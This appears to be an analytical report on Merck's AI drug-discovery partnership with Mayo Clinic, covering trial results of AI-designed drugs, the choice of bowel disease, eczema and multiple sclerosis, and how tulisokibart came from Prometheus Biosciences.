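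Roland reported a similar pattern in more recent data from small and young drug companies. Programmes that used AI had a Phase 1 success rate of 75% over the latest three years, well above that of similar companies' programmes without AI. In Phase 2, the two groups did about equally well. IQVIA checked that each programme had used AI, which makes its figures more reliable than companies' own claims, but the group was fairly small.

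*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body handles it, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that do well on both. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, so even a well-designed molecule will fail if it acts on the wrong target.

Even the Phase 1 advantage may be partly due to the companies' choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI programmes involve well-understood biology and chemistry, so their molecules were less likely to cause unexpected problems. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the results for the earlier group came from the companies themselves, which have a reason to publicise successes.

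Most of this evidence is about designing molecules. In the programmes Roland describes, companies most often used AI to design a drug against a known target, and less often to find the target. The Phase 1 figures are therefore encouraging for Merck's KERMT model and its deal with Isomorphic Labs. They say little about whether AI and Mayo's data will find better targets. Some individual drugs are more informative:

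| Drug and company | Disease | Main role of AI | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Choosing the target and designing the molecule | In Phase 3 |
| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | ALS | Choosing the target | Failed in an early trial |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Atopic dermatitis | Choosing the target | Failed to reduce itch or inflammation in Phase 2a |
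| Zasocitinib, Nimbus and Takeda | Psoriasis | Helping to design a molecule for a known target | Succeeded in Phase 3; FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| GB-0895, Generate:Biomedicines | Severe asthma | Engineering an antibody for a known target | In Phase 3 |
| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Designing a molecule for a known target | Dropped after entering Phase 1 |

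The AI label is questionable even for zasocitinib, the closest of these drugs to approval, because Nimbus relied heavily on physics-based simulations as well as machine learning.

Rentosertib is the best example of what Merck hopes to do. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, Insilico's software picked the target, a protein called TNIK, by analysing molecular data from the tissue of patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The software then helped design rentosertib to block TNIK. The work before human trials took about 18 months instead of the usual four or five years.

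In Phase 2a, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Researchers measured how much air the patients could force out of their lungs after a deep breath. The average rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The difference of about 119 millilitres is promising because lung function normally declines in this disease. But each group had only about 18 people, 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years, and the trial was designed mainly to test safety. Several patients had liver injury that needed monitoring, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial*.

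Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib in July and dosed the first patient on 9 September. It plans to enrol about 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks, which should show whether the improvement is real and lasts. If so, the trial will be strong evidence that software has found at least one good target in patients' tissue.

Verge also looked for its drug's target in patients' tissue, but in the drug's trial a blood marker of nerve damage went up instead of down. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, counts the drug among the field's high-profile setbacks. Recursion used images of cells to help find REC-994. In an early trial, brain lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose, compared with 28% on placebo, but Recursion dropped the drug in 2025. *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes this partly to limited efficacy. These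 cases are too few to give a success rate for AI-chosen targets, and because they are well known, they may not be typical.

Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that a 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's effect on patients so far "disappointingly limited". One of the paper's authors argued in Timmerman Report that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, succeeded because the data for that problem suited AI unusually well. Data on whether a drug will help a patient are much scarcer and messier. Primack and Rychlewski also quote the investor Robert Nelsen, who is more optimistic and thinks more data on cells and populations will eventually transform the industry. Both views give Merck a reason to want Mayo's data, though neither shows that Mayo has enough of the right kind.

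Merck already has one late-stage success in which AI chooses targets, the cancer treatment it is developing with Moderna. Software picks out mutations in each patient's tumour for the immune system to attack. The treatment met its main goals in a Phase 3 trial in 2026. As Primack and Rychlewski point out, this means making decisions for individual patients, which is a different problem from deciding which drug programmes to start.

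AI can also make the choice harder by adding more candidates. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) describes Phase 2 as a bottleneck, where drugs that arrive sooner don't get through any faster.

If AI expanded the earlier list from 100 candidate targets to 1,000 without adding any right ones, the stricter filter would keep 205 targets, of which seven would be right. That is 3.4%, compared with 28% for the original list. In practice, some of the new candidates would presumably be right, and AI may also help test them. But unless AI's suggestions are about as good as the ones Merck's scientists already have, Merck will need Mayo's data more for rejecting targets than for finding new ones.

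## Why start with bowel disease, eczema and multiple sclerosis?

Merck and Mayo Clinic say they chose diseases in which patients need better drugs and in which combining several kinds of data could help. Inflammatory bowel disease fits well, because most patients don't reach remission on current drugs and hospitals routinely collect gut tissue. Merck also already has a drug for it in Phase 3, but its November 2026 list of drugs in mid- and late-stage trials has none for atopic dermatitis or multiple sclerosis.

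### The reasons Merck and Mayo gave

In their announcement, Merck and Mayo described bowel disease, eczema and multiple sclerosis as "high-need" areas where advanced analytics and multimodal data could lead to "more effective and tailored therapies". That description could also apply to lupus, asthma and many other diseases, so it doesn't explain much about why they chose these three.

Greg Hersch of Merck told Healthcare Brew that the two sides had looked at many scientific hypotheses and picked those that best matched what he called "our areas of research" and to which Mayo thought it could contribute most. This suggests that they chose the three diseases by starting from particular questions, such as why a drug stops working in some patients, but they haven't published those questions.

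### Inflammatory bowel disease

In inflammatory bowel disease, the immune system overreacts to gut bacteria in people whose genes make them susceptible and whose gut lining lets too much through. Ulcerative colitis inflames the inner lining of the large intestine, starting at the rectum. Crohn's disease can inflame patches anywhere in the digestive tract and extends through the whole gut wall, so it can narrow the gut or open abnormal tunnels to other organs. About 2.4 million Americans have been diagnosed with one or the other, according to *Biologic and small-molecule therapies for inflammatory bowel disease* (Wu, Yang and Wu, 2026).

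Wu and colleagues collected the results of the main trials in ulcerative colitis. These are the shares of patients in remission after 6 to 12 weeks:

| Drug | What it blocks | On the drug | On placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infliximab | TNF, an inflammatory signal | 38.8% | 14.9% |
| Adalimumab | TNF | 16.5% | 9.3% |
| Vedolizumab | A molecule that guides immune cells to the gut | 16.9% | 5.4% |
| Risankizumab | IL-23, another inflammatory signal | 20.3% | 6.2% |
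| Upadacitinib | JAK1, an enzyme that relays several signals inside cells | 26.1% | 4.8% |

The trials enrolled different kinds of patients and defined remission differently, so the table can't show which drug is best. But in every trial, most patients were not in remission after treatment. Wu and colleagues estimate that any single drug works for at most about half of patients.

One likely reason is that different signals drive the inflammation in different people, so blocking TNF may help one patient and do little for another. A second is scarring, which could leave a patient with symptoms even after the inflammation improves. *Targeting the TL1A pathway in inflammatory bowel disease* (Quraishi, Jairath and Al-Bawardy, 2026) reports that up to half of people with Crohn's disease develop a narrowed gut within 20 years, and no current drug has been shown to prevent or reverse the scarring.

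Patients may also have different amounts of the drug in their blood. *Predictors of Response to Induction Therapy with Ustekinumab* followed 123 Greek patients starting ustekinumab for ulcerative colitis. Those with higher drug levels at week 16 were more likely to have a healthier-looking gut. A higher dose might have helped the others, but a badly inflamed gut can also leak the drug, so their low levels may have been a result of severe disease.

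How well patients do also depends on how doctors use a drug. In October 2026, researchers presented a trial in which doctors kept adjusting treatment with vedolizumab until the patient's gut tissue looked healthy under a microscope. Complications such as hospital stays and surgery were nearly 70% less common than with standard treatment, according to pharmaphorum's *UEGW delegates hear of strides forward in IBD treatment* (2026). If Merck compares patients in Mayo's records, it will have to account for how closely doctors monitored them.

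Bowel disease suits this kind of research because doctors repeatedly look inside the gut and take small tissue samples. A hospital may have samples from the same person before treatment, during it and after a relapse, along with images and notes from each visit. Merck's TEDDY model could use RNA from such tissue, which was scarce in the model's test on childhood Crohn's disease.

### Atopic dermatitis

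In atopic dermatitis, the skin barrier leaks and the immune system reacts to what gets in. Immune cells release signals such as IL-4 and IL-13, which weaken the barrier further, and IL-31, which causes itching. Scratching then does more damage. About one in ten people of European descent carry a gene variant that disables filaggrin, a protein that helps hold the barrier together. The variant roughly triples the risk of eczema, though most carriers never get it.

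The current drugs for eczema work better than those for bowel disease. In one of the main trials of dupilumab, which blocks IL-4 and IL-13, 38% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 10% on placebo. In a trial of upadacitinib, the figures were 62% on the higher dose and 8% on placebo. When researchers compared the two drugs directly, 71% of patients on upadacitinib and 61% on dupilumab had an improvement of at least 75%. But upadacitinib's class of drugs carries the FDA's strongest safety warning, for risks including serious infections, blood clots and cancer.

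A new eczema drug therefore has to beat good competitors or help patients whom existing drugs don't help. Merck would need to know who those patients are. Studies of skin samples have found more activity in the IL-17 pathway in East Asian patients than in patients of European descent. Mayo's partner hospital in Seoul could help Merck study such differences.

Mayo may have fewer useful samples for eczema than for bowel disease, because doctors usually diagnose eczema by looking at the skin, without taking a biopsy. Researchers can collect new samples fairly easily by peeling off the outermost skin cells with adhesive tape, although this misses the deeper layers, where many of the immune cells are. Photographs would also help if doctors took them regularly.

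BenevolentAI's failed drug BEN-2293 is also a discouraging precedent for using AI to choose eczema targets.

### Multiple sclerosis

In multiple sclerosis, immune cells enter the brain and spinal cord and attack myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. At first, most patients have relapses, in which they may lose some vision or feeling for weeks and then partly recover. Many later get steadily worse without relapses, probably because of inflammation already inside the brain and the slow loss of damaged nerve fibres.

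Current multiple sclerosis drugs are good at preventing relapses. In two trials of ocrelizumab, which removes immune cells called B cells, patients averaged 0.16 relapses a year, compared with 0.29 on an older drug. Ocrelizumab did much less for people whose disease progressed steadily from the start. In a trial of these patients, disability worsened in 33% of those on ocrelizumab and 39% of those on placebo.

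In multiple sclerosis, the greatest need is for drugs that slow the worsening of disability, and genetic evidence suggests that these will require different targets from existing drugs. In 2023, a study of more than 22,000 patients found a variant linked to how fast the disease gets worse. People with two copies needed a walking aid about 3.7 years earlier than people with none. The variant lies near genes active in the brain and spinal cord, while most of the variants that raise the risk of getting the disease affect immune cells. Mayo's long-term patient records could help Merck look for more variants linked to progression, since researchers need to know how each patient's disability changed over many years.

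Merck's models of cells are harder to apply to multiple sclerosis than to bowel disease, mainly because doctors rarely take samples from a living patient's brain. Researchers depend instead on scans, blood, spinal fluid and donated brains. TEDDY can't use scans, and blood cells may reveal little about what is happening inside the brain.

Stored blood has nevertheless led to two major discoveries. In 2022, researchers used US military samples to show that the risk of multiple sclerosis rose 32-fold after infection with the Epstein-Barr virus. This was possible only because the military had kept blood it took from recruits years before they fell ill.

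Mayo made the other discovery itself, without AI. In 2004, a team led by Vanda Lennon and Brian Weinshenker reported an antibody in the blood of people with neuromyelitis optica, which doctors had often mistaken for multiple sclerosis. The antibody helped doctors tell the two apart, which matters because some multiple sclerosis drugs make neuromyelitis optica worse. Companies have since developed drugs for neuromyelitis optica. In a trial of one of them, eculizumab, 3% of patients on the drug relapsed, compared with 43% on placebo. Merck and Mayo could hardly hope for a better result from dividing a disease into types.

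### What the three diseases have in common

In all three diseases, the immune system damages the patient's own body. The diseases often begin in childhood or early adulthood, their symptoms come and go, and they can last for decades. That makes long medical records more useful than they would be for a disease that kills or clears up within a year.

Some drugs also work in more than one of the three:

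| Drug | Bowel disease | Atopic dermatitis | Multiple sclerosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upadacitinib | Approved | Approved | Not approved |
| Ozanimod | Approved for ulcerative colitis | Not approved | Approved |
| Natalizumab | Approved for Crohn's disease | Not approved | Approved |
| TNF blockers | Several approved | Not approved | More relapses than placebo in a 1999 trial |

Natalizumab works in both bowel disease and multiple sclerosis because it blocks part of a molecule that immune cells use to enter the gut and the brain. Keeping immune cells out of the brain puts patients at risk of a rare and often fatal brain infection. Vedolizumab blocks only the version of the molecule that guides cells to the gut, so it is safer but would be little use in multiple sclerosis.

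Blocking the same target can help one immune disease and worsen another. TNF blockers, for example, transformed the treatment of bowel disease but can make multiple sclerosis worse. By studying the three diseases together, Merck could look for shared targets and for signs that blocking a target would have opposite effects in different diseases.

### Merck has little in two of the three

Merck's *Our Pipeline at a glance* (2026), updated on 2 November, lists two drugs for bowel disease. Tulisokibart is in trials for ulcerative colitis and Crohn's disease. MK-8690, an antibody against an immune protein called CD30L, is at an earlier stage for ulcerative colitis. Merck also has experience selling such drugs, having marketed infliximab in Europe until 2024.

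The list has nothing for eczema or multiple sclerosis. The closest match for eczema is tulisokibart for hidradenitis suppurativa, a different skin disease, in which the drug succeeded in a Phase 2b trial (Russo (2026), in *Merck’s anti-TL1A antibody secures a win in ph. 2 hidradenitis suppurativa trial*). The well-known multiple sclerosis drugs Rebif and Mavenclad belong to the German Merck KGaA, a separate company that has no part in the Mayo agreement.

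The list leaves out Phase 1 and earlier work, so Merck could have eczema or multiple sclerosis projects that outsiders can't see. Hersch's remark about "our areas of research" suggests it does. If it doesn't, Merck may have picked these diseases because it wants to start working on them.

The agreement can help Merck sooner in bowel disease than in eczema or multiple sclerosis. Mayo's records could show which patients are most likely to need a drug like tulisokibart, or how people usually fare on competing drugs. In the other two diseases, Merck would first have to find a target and make a drug.

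### How tulisokibart reached Merck

Tulisokibart is the closest precedent for what Merck hopes to do with Mayo. It came from Prometheus Biosciences, a San Diego company with rights to use samples and records from people with bowel disease. Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, had collected them for more than 20 years. Prometheus used machine learning on these data to look for drug targets and for genetic markers that could predict which patients would respond to treatment.

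Its lead target was TL1A, a protein that immune cells make when they detect microbes. TL1A attaches to a receptor called DR3 on other immune cells, which then produce more inflammatory signals. TL1A also acts on the cells that make scar tissue. A drug that blocked it might therefore reduce both inflammation and scarring, which existing drugs don't do.

The evidence from mice was encouraging, but Merck couldn't have known from it alone how well a TL1A drug would work. Mice that made too much TL1A developed inflamed intestines, according to Quraishi and colleagues. Removing TL1A's receptor, DR3, prevented a Crohn's-like disease in another kind of mouse, but removing TL1A only changed how fast the disease developed, so something else may also activate DR3. Mice also lack a decoy protein that binds TL1A in people.

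The main human test was ARTEMIS-UC, a Phase 2 trial in 178 people with moderate to severe ulcerative colitis. Half received tulisokibart through a drip on the first day and at weeks 2, 6 and 10, and half received a placebo. Patients counted as in remission at week 12 if they had no rectal bleeding, normal or nearly normal stool frequency, and little or no visible inflammation, according to *TL1A as a Target in Inflammatory Bowel Disease*.

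Prometheus had also developed a genetic test to identify people likely to respond. Some variants near TNFSF15, the gene for TL1A, raise the risk of bowel disease. If TL1A contributes more to the disease in people with certain variants, blocking it should help them more. The trial had one cohort of 135 patients enrolled regardless of their test result and another of 43 patients who all tested positive.

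In the open cohort, 26% of patients on tulisokibart were in remission at week 12, compared with 1% on placebo. Nearly half of these patients had already tried other advanced drugs, so this was a strong result. Prometheus announced it in December 2022, and four months later Merck agreed to buy the company for $10.8 billion.

### Did the genetic test help?

If the test worked well, patients with a positive result should have benefited much more than the average patient. They didn't:

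| Patients | Number | In remission on tulisokibart | In remission on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open cohort, any test result | 135 | 26% | 1% | 25 points |
| Positive test, from both cohorts | 75 | 32% | 11% | 21 points |

Wu and colleagues also give the 32% and 11% figures. More of the test-positive patients reached remission, whether on the drug or on placebo, and the difference between the two was slightly smaller. The placebo rates are probably mostly chance, since they come from one patient out of 67 and about four out of 37.

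The trial was too small to rule out a modestly useful test, but it makes a very good one very unlikely. About a quarter of the open cohort tested positive. If the drug's true benefit were 34 points in people who tested positive and 22 in everyone else, the average would still be 25 points, and 34 is within the margin of error for the test-positive group, which ran from 2 to 38 points. With a very good test, the benefits might be 55 and 15 points, which would also average 25, but 55 is far above that range.

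Quraishi and colleagues call the added value of such tests modest and expect the Phase 3 trials to settle the question. If the test turns out to add little, it would be a mistake for Merck to restrict the drug to people who pass it, because about three-quarters of patients would miss out. Researchers are also studying TL1A levels in blood and gut tissue as possible predictors, according to *Targeted Therapies in Inflammatory Bowel Disease*. These levels might be better predictors than an inherited variant because they can show how much TL1A a patient is making now.

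### Tulisokibart in late 2026

In June, Merck (2026) announced that tulisokibart had met its main goal, remission at week 12, in a Phase 3 trial in ulcerative colitis. It was the first drug against TL1A to do so, but Merck gave no figures. A second Phase 3 trial is testing whether patients stay well on longer treatment. Merck was due to report those results in 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Merck’s $11B anti-TL1A bet delivers 1 win, 1 loss*. The Phase 3 trial in Crohn's disease was also continuing. Merck's November list didn't show any regulator reviewing the drug.

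Without the figures, outsiders can't tell how tulisokibart compares with its rivals. In a Phase 2b trial of Roche's TL1A antibody, afimkibart, 35% of patients on one dose were in remission after 14 weeks, compared with 12% on placebo, BioSpace reported. Patients can start afimkibart with an injection under the skin, but they need a drip to start tulisokibart. Citi analysts told clients that doctors would probably prefer existing drugs to tulisokibart unless the full results showed a clear advantage, Fierce Biotech reported.

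On average, analysts expect tulisokibart's sales to peak at around $4 billion a year. That would be a big success for most drugs, but it is less than a quarter of what Merck may lose each year in Keytruda sales.

### What Cedars-Sinai's data contributed

Prometheus didn't discover TL1A in Cedars-Sinai's records, so its story doesn't prove that hospital data can produce a drug. Scientists had identified the protein in 2002, and a Japanese genetic study linked its gene to bowel disease in 2005. Cedars-Sinai's researchers then did important work on the target, including experiments in mice that suggested blocking it could reduce scarring.

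Other companies reached the same target, apparently without Cedars-Sinai's collection. Pfizer originally developed the antibody that Roche now owns, and Teva started a third, duvakitug, which it is now developing with Sanofi. All three are in Phase 3. Without Prometheus, patients would probably still be getting a TL1A drug at about the same time.

The hospital's data seem to have helped mainly by giving Prometheus, a small company, the confidence to bet on TL1A and a plan for testing it. That was still worth a lot of money to the company's shareholders, who included Cedars-Sinai.

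More patient data might have helped Merck decide whether to run its trial in lung scarring, which failed. The trial had a reasonable basis, because blocking TL1A had reduced lung scarring in mice and human lung cells had responded to the protein in the laboratory. But Dean Li of Merck told analysts he didn't know of any drug of this general kind that had worked in the disease. Stored lung tissue from similar patients could have shown whether TL1A was unusually active in them, though that wouldn't have guaranteed a better decision.

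If regulators approve a TL1A drug in 2027, approval will have come 22 years after the Japanese study, close to the 21-year average for programmes that began with a genetic finding. Merck avoided most of that wait by paying $10.8 billion for a drug that had already passed Phase 2. With Mayo, it is starting much earlier, when each idea costs far less but is much more likely to fail.

### Quotient and Harvard

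In March 2026, Merck also signed a deal with Quotient Therapeutics to find bowel disease targets. According to Buntz, the search will use somatic genomics, the study of mutations that cells pick up during a person's life rather than those inherited from parents.

In 2020, researchers found that patches of the colon lining in people with ulcerative colitis often had mutations in genes of the IL-17 pathway. Cells with these mutations had apparently survived the inflammation better than their neighbours and spread. If a mutation that weakens a protein helps gut cells survive, a drug that blocks the protein might protect cells without the mutation. However, some mutations that help a cell survive also help it become cancerous, so Merck would have to check each target for this risk.

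Quotient's approach and Mayo's data would complement each other. Quotient could find a mutation that seems to protect gut cells, and Mayo's records could show whether people with more gut cells carrying it have milder disease. Neither Merck nor Mayo has said it plans to do this.

Merck's project with Harvard Medical School, announced in April 2025, covers immune diseases more broadly. The partners want to build AI models that find new biomarkers, partly by using knowledge graphs, which are databases of known links between things such as genes, diseases and drugs (Raley). A biomarker that predicted who would respond to a drug could help Merck in all three diseases in the Mayo partnership. Prometheus was looking for this kind of biomarker when it developed its genetic test, using two decades of samples from one hospital.
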